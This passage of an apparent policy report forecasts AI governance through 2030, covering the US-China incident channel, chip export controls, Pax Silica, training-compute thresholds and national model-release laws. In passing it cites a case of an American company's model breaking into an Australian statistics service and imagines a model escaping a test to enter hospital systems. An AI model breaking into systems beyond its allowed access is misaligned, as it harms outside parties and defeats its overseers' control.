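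The texts do not address some questions at all. None limits the computing power a company may use for training or specifies whether a government must stop the publication of a dangerous model. None specifies who is responsible when an AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps, is run from one country and breaks into computers in another.

### The US-China incident channel

In Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for incidents. The White House then published its account in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are only about fifty words each, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)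 reproduces both.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
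| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The difference in names is probably harmless. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own text. If a later administration took the American term literally, it could argue that the channel covers only systems far more capable than people, which would exclude a break-in by an ordinary model.

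The missing definition matters more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

American officials have hinted at two thresholds for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the pre-summit talks, described each government giving prompt notice of a serious incident involving its own country's models. The second version is broader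 in one respect, since an incident can be serious without threatening national security. But it might not cover an American criminal using a Chinese model that anyone can download, if each government waited for the other to report the incident.

Chinese commentary has gone into more detail. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The piece proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if one side fails to report. These are most of the elements a working rule would need, and the September texts lack them.

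In the Medicare case, an American company's model got into an Australian statistics service. This would probably not qualify under the American pre-summit proposal, since it posed little threat to the security of the United States or China. It might qualify under a threshold based on loss of control. Under either threshold, any warning would go to Beijing and not to Canberra, because the channel is bilateral.

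#### What happened in November

The best-documented event is the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, which lasted about an hour. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session of the dialogue. On 10 November Bessent had announced that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the dialogue still had no separate date. On 24 November *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

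Accounts of the leaders' meeting differ. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In the third, no major operation should begin without human involvement. A drone choosing its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the other two.

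The Chinese readout, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. In it, Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The leaders may well have discussed both topics, but one official's television interview is weak evidence of a military agreement, and forecasters should not yet count it as a rule China has accepted.

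The precedent from 2024 is clearer because both governments affirmed it. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries up to then. The same article recalls that their first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024 under the National Security Council and the State Department on the American side, did not survive the change of administration. The new talks may be vulnerable too, since they have so far depended heavily on Bessent and on meetings between two presidents, one of whom leaves office in January 2029.

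#### How earlier incident channels got their definitions

Journalists have compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed to install the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not list events that would require a message. They filled that gap just over eight years later, in September 1971, when they agreed to tell each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. At the same pace, the United States and China would agree on reportable AI incidents in late 2034.

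Governments acted much faster on nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, and Swedish monitors detected the fallout first. Within five months governments had negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it on the first day. The negotiators could work quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. The convention still has a loose threshold. It requires a state to report a release that could matter for another state's radiological safety, but sets no figure for how much radiation that means.

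These two cases suggest that rivals can bind themselves to report accidents without mutual trust or a precise definition, and that when they do so depends heavily on whether something goes badly wrong. But a reporting duty is easier to accept than a limit on technology, so neither case shows that the same governments would accept limits on AI.

### How AI compares with space, condition by condition

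The earlier treaty cases turned on five conditions. AI differs from space resources on most of them, and not always in the same direction.

| Condition | Space resources | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Moderate, in launches and landers | Strong in advanced chips, weak for models already published |
| Harm to outsiders | Small so far | Already crosses borders and can reach the country that causes it |
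| Verification | Landings easy to see, quantities hard to check | Large data centres easy to see, copies and behaviour of models hard to check |
| Agreement among rivals | On extraction, not ownership | On human control in general, not on rules |
| Time pressure | Low | High |

The chokepoint gives the United States and a few partners more power over AI than anyone has over lunar ice, but only for rules that can be enforced through chips. Nobody can withhold a model that is already on thousands of private computers. China is also trying to end its dependence. Bessent acknowledged in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to import because they were trying to build their own.

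Of the factors in the table, harm gives the strongest reason to expect AI agreements to develop differently from space agreements. A badly run lunar mine would mostly inconvenience other miners, while an AI model that escapes a test can enter a hospital's computers in a country with no AI industry. It could also damage its developer's own country, and the same risk of harm at home made acting alone unattractive on ozone. But the harm from AI so far has been modest compared with ozone loss or Chernobyl, and analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) disagreed on how likely a catastrophe is.

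The incident channel depends almost entirely on the honesty of companies and then of their governments. Other countries can see a rocket launch, but a strange result inside a company's test environment may be known only to a dozen employees. This is a reason to expect vague reporting rules, since a precise duty that nobody can check gives an advantage to whoever ignores it.

Agreement among rivals is shallow. The United States and China have both endorsed human control, but neither has defined the phrase. They disagree openly about institutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The American delegation at COPUOS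 takes a similar position on space.

Space and AI also differ in a way that the five conditions do not capture. In space the open question was whether a company could gain a right, and a government that answered yes attracted investors. In AI most of the open questions are about restrictions, and a government that answers first may drive companies away, or fears that it will. National laws on space resources therefore favoured the industry by filling a gap, whereas a country can often favour its AI industry by leaving the gap unfilled.

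### Will AI rules follow the same path?

AI governance may follow the same pattern as space resources, because broad texts already exist, the UN forums cannot make rules, and the United States resists giving them more power. Governments with large AI industries are therefore likely to act through their own laws and contracts, then look for partners. The United States has a coalition on AI supply chains, Pax Silica. China could build one too, since Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

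This argument is persuasive about who will move first but weaker on what happens next. When the Artemis Accords opened for signature, no rival was ready to mine the Moon, and nobody was offering smaller countries a competing text on ownership. In AI, China is already a major supplier, and its models are available to countries that dislike American terms, so two coalitions with different rules are more plausible than a single one that grows to 78 members. Defenders of the comparison can reply that Russia and China never joined the Accords either, and that a coalition can still shape its members' conduct. That reply works for landing sites but doesn't help much with AI models, because they can be copied from one coalition to the other as files.

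A second group wants a framework convention on AI followed by protocols. Villalobos and Maas have argued for one, and several governance researchers have drafted similar proposals. This approach would let governments start with the little they agree on, such as scientific assessment and reporting, and add limits as evidence accumulates. The UN panel could supply the evidence, as scientists did on ozone. Small countries would have a vote, which they lack in the Shenzhen talks.

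The six earlier framework conventions took a median of about six and a half years to produce a protocol. At that pace, an AI protocol could arrive by the end of 2030 only if governments had adopted its framework by the middle of 2024. The Council of Europe did adopt a convention in May 2024, so a typical delay would produce a protocol around November 2030, but China is outside it and it excludes the most contentious subjects. Negotiators with a draft ready can move much faster after a disaster, as they did in 1986, and this is probably the best reason to write protocols early even if nobody expects to sign them soon.

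Others think space is a poor guide to AI altogether. Forty-eight years passed between the Outer Space Treaty and the first ownership law, whereas AI companies were selling their products to hundreds of millions of people before most governments had any rules for AI. The rivalry over AI is also sharper. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American chip curbs in the week of the Shenzhen meeting as a test of the détente.

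Faster technology doesn't necessarily speed up treaties, because it can just as easily make a draft obsolete before delegates finish it. Governments then fall back on national measures, as they did in space. Rivals can still strike narrow bargains. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. The nuclear suppliers managed this in 1975. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, believes both sides want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, according to ThePrint.

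Space resources are a reasonable guide to the order in which countries will try the routes for filling gaps in AI agreements, starting with national measures and ending with the UN. They are a bad guide to the timing and offer little evidence about whether a rule will hold when a rival with equal technology refuses it. For those questions, the nuclear suppliers are a better comparison where chips are involved, and the responses to ozone depletion or Chernobyl are better where harm is involved.

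### From a vague clause to a probability

Forecasts about AI governance are often too vague to score. "The world will agree on AI safety" could describe either the outcome of the New Delhi summit or a treaty with inspectors. A useful forecast starts by stating the gap as a question, naming the text that leaves it open and setting a date. For the incident channel, the question is which AI incidents a government must report to other governments, and the date is 31 December 2030.

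Three outcomes then need definitions, because they correspond to the three routes:

- Matching national rules: at least three of the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India have a nationwide legal duty (EU-wide, for the EU) on developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to a public authority.
- A coalition rule: at least five states have agreed on a text, open to others, that specifies which incidents they will report to each other.
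- A binding rule with both powers: the United States and China are both legally bound by an international agreement that requires them to report AI incidents.

These can all happen together, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent. A secret understanding would not count towards any of them, because nobody could check it.

The next step is to make a starting estimate from the earlier cases. In two of the five, seabed mining and ozone, several leading states adopted similar national measures within about five years of the first such measure. Coalitions produced a text in three of the five, on the seabed, nuclear exports and space. The six framework conventions are a better basis for estimating the chance of a binding rule within five years. Only the ozone convention produced a substantial protocol in that time.

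Raw fractions from such small samples imply too much certainty. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so *s* successes in *n* cases give an estimate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The estimates are 43 per cent (3/7) for matching national rules, 57 per cent (4/7) for a coalition rule, and 25 per cent (2/8) for a binding rule. The last figure assumes that a framework already exists, and all three are probably too high because they come from famous cases.

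The next step is to adjust for the conditions, which is easiest with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A forecaster multiplies the odds by more than 1 for a condition that makes the event more likely and by less than 1 for one that makes it less likely. Five cases can't justify extreme multipliers, so it is sensible to keep each between a half and two. The multipliers are judgements, but writing them down lets a critic dispute one of them instead of the whole forecast.

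For matching national rules on incidents, the starting odds are 3 to 4, or 0.75. Time pressure and visible harm justify doubling them. The EU's AI Act already contains a reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, so only two more jurisdictions are needed, which justifies multiplying the odds by a further 1.25. The final odds are 0.75 × 2 × 1.25 = 1.88, a probability of about 65 per cent.

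The starting odds for a coalition rule are 4 to 3, or 1.33. Negotiators already have a text to work from, because the OECD published a definition of an AI incident in 2024 and a common reporting framework in 2025. In earlier cases, an existing text helped a lot when an emergency arrived, so a multiplier of 1.5 seems fair. American suspicion of international rules lowers the odds a little, with a multiplier of 0.8. Timing lowers them more. The earlier coalition texts came four to six years after the first national law or the treaty itself. If we count from August 2025, when the EU's duties for these models began to apply, a coalition rule would come between 2029 and 2031, and a multiplier of 0.6 allows for missing the deadline. The resulting odds are about 0.96, which is a probability of 49 per cent.

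A binding rule that includes both powers has to be forecast differently, because no existing framework contains both and the odds depend heavily on whether there is a disaster. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance by the middle of 2030 of an AI incident that both governments publicly treat as a grave cross-border emergency. If it happens, the chance of a binding reporting agreement before the end of 2030 might be 15 per cent. If it doesn't, 2 per cent seems generous while Washington rejects anything that resembles global governance. The overall chance is then 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.02, or about 5 per cent.

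| Outcome for incident reporting by the end of 2030 | Starting estimate | Judgement after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Matching national rules in at least three major AI jurisdictions | 43% | 65% |
| A coalition rule among at least five states | 57% | 50% |
| A binding rule that includes the United States and China | At most 25% | 5% |

The United States and China could also publish a shared, non-binding threshold for their own channel, which would satisfy none of the three definitions. The chance that they do so by the end of 2030 is perhaps 35 per cent. Both sides have shown interest in the subject, and a short list of examples would require little of them. But the hotline had no notification duty for its first eight years, the Geneva dialogue lapsed after one change of president, and another change is due in January 2029.

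Computing power, model release and AI agents each need their own starting points and multipliers, because a rule on chips can use a chokepoint that a rule on published models cannot. The estimates should also change with events. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. A joint text there with even two or three examples of reportable incidents would raise the 35 per cent estimate considerably, while another general endorsement of human control would hardly change it.

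## Forecasting rules on computing power

Compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, depends on advanced chips that a handful of companies design and make. This makes compute easier for governments to control than a published model. But international AI agreements don't settle who may buy or rent large amounts of compute, who must report a large training run, or whether some runs are too large to allow. The United States is deciding on its own who may buy, through export controls. A few governments have reporting rules, and none caps the size of a training run.

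In the Wassenaar Arrangement, an older forum, 42 states coordinate their exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It could in principle have dealt with chip sales, but it decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so the United States has bypassed it.

### American chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan or South Korea can fall under American law if the manufacturer used American technology. The United States can therefore set conditions on a chip sale between two foreign companies, whereas Luxembourg's space law binds only Luxembourg's courts and companies.

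In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to use this power to build a worldwide system. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different licence requirements. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

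American policy then moved in two directions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that since 15 January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough supply. In May, however, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located. Chinese companies could still rent chips that others owned in third countries.

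The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets these rentals. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS measures compute in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million, for one data centre or for several linked ones.

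An Nvidia H100, which analysts commonly use as a yardstick, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. If a Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence. If it rents out 700, it stays below the threshold unless other Chinese customers in the same building push the total above it. The rule also covers a data centre that changes its customers after buying the chips. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

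BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also led the pre-summit AI talks with China, and the rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Washington might therefore trade away part of the rule in a later deal.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 to close the same loophole, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. A president would find a statute harder to undo than an agency's interim rule, but the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

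### China's countermeasures

China has a chokepoint of its own. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, puts China's share of rare-earth mining at 69 per cent and of refining at almost 90 per cent. In 2023 China imposed export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export some products containing Chinese rare earths. That measure closely copied the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce. The institute expects other countries to depend on Chinese refining for at least another decade.

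Each government can therefore hurt the other's industry, which makes a complete American embargo on chips less likely. This leverage also gives both sides something to exchange, although so far they have exchanged trade concessions rather than limits on training.

### Pax Silica compared with the Artemis Accords

The United States launched Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains, in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*. Nine of them joined in June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) described a summit that month full of investors and officials looking for partners. The European Union signed on the day of the summit, according to the European Commission's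 *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

A separate AI Opportunity Statement, which promotes access to AI, has 35 signatories. It is easy to confuse with the declaration, so anyone counting members should check which text a news report refers to.

The Pax Silica Declaration requires little of its signatories, and Ng (2025) describes it as non-binding in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*. Signatories will encourage partnerships across the "strategic stacks" of the technology supply chain, which range from minerals and energy to compute and AI models, and they aim to build trusted data centres and cables. In Ng's account, they do not promise to refuse chips to anyone, or to report or limit training runs.

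On 15 November 2026 ten members went a little further in San Francisco, agreeing on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. They also proposed five working groups and called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect such technologies and infrastructure (Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026)). The call for enforcement comes closest to a rule on who may buy compute, but it supports each government's existing controls without specifying what they should be.

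| | Artemis Accords | Pax Silica Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | NASA, the State Department and a White House council; founders could comment | An initiative of the State Department, led by its under secretary Jacob Helberg |
| Legal force | Political commitment | Non-binding declaration |
| Growth | 8 signatories at launch, 25 after more than two years | 7 at launch, 25 after about eight months |
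| Inducements | A possible part in lunar missions, ties with Washington | Investment, partnerships, a better place in the queue for scarce technology |
| Position on the gap | Extraction is not inherently appropriation | None on who may buy compute or how much |

Pax Silica may have grown faster partly because AI investment matters to more governments than a place on a lunar mission does. The Elcano institute distinguishes allies, which help build the supply chain, from clients, which only buy from it, and expects allies to get priority if supplies run short. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but notes it is unclear how either would be financed.

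Membership does not exempt a country from American licensing. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco text. On the same day, Washington released the remote-access rule, which also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on to China. The rule exempts American companies operating in those countries, but not coalition partners.

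Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some commentators nevertheless expect a club whose members could enforce chokepoints together. The State Department, however, has always presented the project as being more about AI than chips. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it an "exclusive small circle" and a blockade. Both descriptions are premature, because the members have not published a common list of controlled items. They include the main makers of chips and chip-making machines outside Taiwan, so they could write such a list, as the nuclear suppliers did.

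### Treaty proposals and training thresholds

Researchers have proposed rules to fill the gap. Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and found that most would regulate models whose training used more than a set number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold works as a first filter because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and officials can measure compute before anyone knows what the model can do.

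Proposals differ on what should happen above the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues want strict audits, with a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause a project. Other proposals add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory could train models, and sometimes a third, above which nobody could.

The total computation in a training run is the speed of the chips multiplied by the share of that speed the run uses and by the running time. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good example because its capacity is public. *Huawei Horinger*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the site can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations per second. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, which roughly halves the speed to 8 × 10¹⁹. If the run uses 40 per cent of that, the site delivers 3.2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations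 per second. Over ten days, or 864,000 seconds, the run would total about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The table shows the same arithmetic for the main thresholds. The last column shows how long a run would take on rented chips just below the new American limit.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Time at Horinger | Time just below the US rental limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 31 seconds | 56 minutes |
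| 10²³ | Bilge's treaty | 52 minutes | 4 days |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 9 hours | 39 days |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; the EU's AI Act | 3.6 days | 1 year |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 36 days | 11 years |

The thresholds in the treaty proposals differ by a factor of 10,000, partly because their aims differ. A threshold of 10²¹ would cover hundreds of ordinary research projects, while the EU's figure was meant to single out the largest models. The American rental limit has a similar effect to a training threshold, though it was not designed as one. A Chinese company that stayed just below the limit at one site would need about a year to train a model that the EU presumes to carry systemic risk.

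Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010. At that rate, the largest training runs become ten times larger about every 20 months. Over six and a half years, the median time that earlier framework conventions took to produce a protocol, they would grow nearly 10,000-fold. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. A treaty on compute would need something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustable limits.

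Critics also doubt that training compute is a good measure of risk. The link between compute and capability is an observed pattern and could weaken. Researchers disagree about whether to count the compute developers use to improve a model after its main training or to let it reason at length when it answers.

### What verification would need

Each number in the calculation needs its own evidence. Outsiders can find a large data centre fairly easily. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. Their central estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at Horinger would take about eight days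 at the low end of that range and about two at the high end.

Narrowing that range would require a register of chips, with serial numbers and inspections to confirm where they are. Inspectors would also need access to operating logs or tamper-resistant devices that record use, because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. They could check a company's declared computing total against the size of its model and the amount of data it trained on. They would also have to look for training runs split among several sites.

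China and the United States would both find this intrusive. A register would be the easiest part to start with, since manufacturers already know how many chips they sell, but it would omit smuggled chips.

### How long the chokepoint may last

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China and has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Comparing single sites can mislead, because a country might spread its chips over many smaller ones, but national production figures show an even wider gap. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's.

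The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. If Huawei relied only on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to rise quickly after that. But Huawei's chips would still trail by three to four years in 2030 because its manufacturer can't buy the machines that print the smallest circuits.

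China has fewer problems with buildings and power. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds there, compared with 56 in the United States. If Chinese factories solve the memory problem sooner than expected, their customers will have data centres for the chips.

For now, China cannot supply AI chips to other countries on a large scale either. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling AI chips abroad. A government that dislikes American conditions therefore has no equivalent alternative, whereas buyers of nuclear equipment could sometimes go to China.

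Washington could weaken the chokepoint before Huawei does. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Chinese buyers have ordered few of the chips they may import, so the chokepoint has weakened only slightly, but its future depends heavily on decisions in Washington and Beijing. On present evidence, it should remain strong until about 2028 and useful until 2030.

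### The forecast

Four outcomes can be scored on 31 December 2030:

- Chip licences: the United States still requires a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies.
- A coalition list: at least five states have published a common text, open to others, that specifies which chips, chip-making machines or computing services they will control.
- Reporting: at least three of the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India legally require developers to notify a public authority of models trained above a compute threshold.
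- A binding limit: the United States and China are both legally bound by an international agreement that limits large training runs or requires governments to report them to each other.

The chip licences are the rule most likely to remain in force. Administrations of both parties have kept them since 2022, and even the looser policy of January 2026 still requires them. The estimate is 90 per cent and not higher because a major trade deal could end them.

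For the coalition list, the earlier cases give starting odds of 4 to 3. The members' control over chip-making justifies multiplying the odds by 1.5. The United States can already regulate foreign sales under its own law and needs a common text less than the nuclear suppliers did, which halves the odds. Governments may also prefer private deals, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023 when they aligned their controls on chip-making machines without publishing an agreement. This possibility halves the odds again. The final odds are 1.33 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5, a probability of one in three.

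The starting odds for national reporting rules are 0.75. The EU already requires notification at 10²⁵ FLOP, and South Korea has attached safety duties to models above 10²⁶, which justifies a multiplier of 1.5. But the United States dropped its own requirement when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and legislators may switch to measures that go out of date more slowly, so a multiplier of 0.75 is reasonable. The resulting odds are about 0.84, or a probability of about 46 per cent.

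A binding limit is less likely than a binding agreement to report incidents, because it would constrain companies that both governments are trying to help. The chance of a limit might be 6 per cent after a grave cross-border emergency and 0.5 per cent without one. If the chance of such an emergency is 25 per cent, as before, the overall chance of a limit is about 2 per cent.

| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Starting estimate | Judgement after adjustment |
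|---|---|---|
| The United States still requires chip licences for China | None from the earlier cases | 90% |
| A published coalition list among at least five states | 57% | 33% |
| Reporting duties above a compute threshold in three jurisdictions | 43% | 46% |
| A binding limit or reporting duty that includes the United States and China | At most 25% | 2% |

Several events should change these estimates. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. If BIS then exempts Pax Silica members that adopt matching controls, the coalition list becomes more likely than not, because governments would gain chips by agreeing to it. Large approvals of H200s or newer chips for China would lower both the licensing and the coalition estimates. A resumption of Huawei's exports would also lower both, because it would give third countries an alternative. An agreement between Washington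 and Beijing to exchange even basic figures on their largest training runs would be the first real evidence for a binding rule, and might raise that estimate to 5 or 10 per cent.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the American frontier with far fewer chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes this to smuggled Nvidia chips, rented ones and the use of American models' outputs for training, and puts the American lead at only about nine months, even after Washington and American laboratories acted against all three in November. Chinese companies are also learning to manage without Nvidia. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Nvidia's 25-fold advantage over Huawei in output gives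 the United States a lead of less than a year, a rule on compute may do very little to determine who can build powerful AI.

The objection is right about capability but weaker as a prediction about rules. Two of the three methods Parekh lists relied on American chips, so the results partly show how easy the controls were to evade before November 2026. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, which the gap between the best models does not measure. If Chinese laboratories are still within a year of the frontier at the end of 2027, after a full year without easy rentals, officials will find the controls harder to defend. In that case the 90 per cent estimate should fall to perhaps 75, but not much further, because governments often keep export controls long after their effect has faded.

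## Forecasting rules on model release

A company can release an AI model by selling access to a copy on its own servers or by publishing its trained parameters for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. International agreements do not settle what testing must come before a release, who may stop one, or whether open-weight models need different treatment.

The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to a rule on testing. Its parties must require tests "where appropriate" before an AI system is first used, but the negotiators did not specify which tests or what counts as passing. The New Delhi declaration is non-binding and relies on voluntary safety measures, according to MeriTalk. Governments have therefore filled the gap mostly through their own laws, and in the United States through state laws.

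### Release rules by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Duty before release | Power to stop a release | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Documentation; risk testing for the largest | Commission can order withdrawal | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
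| California | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly from companies with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | None | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Similar to California | Similar to California | None | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US federal government | A classified test of cyber skills | Up to 30 days of government access, voluntary | Export-control letters, disputed in court | None for declining review | In use but unpublished |
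| China | Generative AI services for the public that could sway opinion | Security assessment and filing | Regulators can refuse a filing or suspend a service | Set by other laws | In force since August 2023 |
| South Korea | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Assess and reduce risks | Ministry can order corrections | 30 million won, about $20,000 | In force since January 2026, with fines on hold for at least a year |

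The EU's AI Act has the broadest set of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can handle many kinds of task, must publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Most must also write technical documentation, but providers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt unless the model is large enough to carry "systemic risk". Providers of these largest models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

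A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a risk report before releasing a model and, with some exceptions, to bring in outside evaluators. The European Commission does not approve models in advance, so it has to act after a release, when thousands of copies of an open-weight model may already exist.

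California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and what they found when they assessed a new model, but the state cannot block the release. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a bill with a clause that would have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated the removal of that clause before the law was final.

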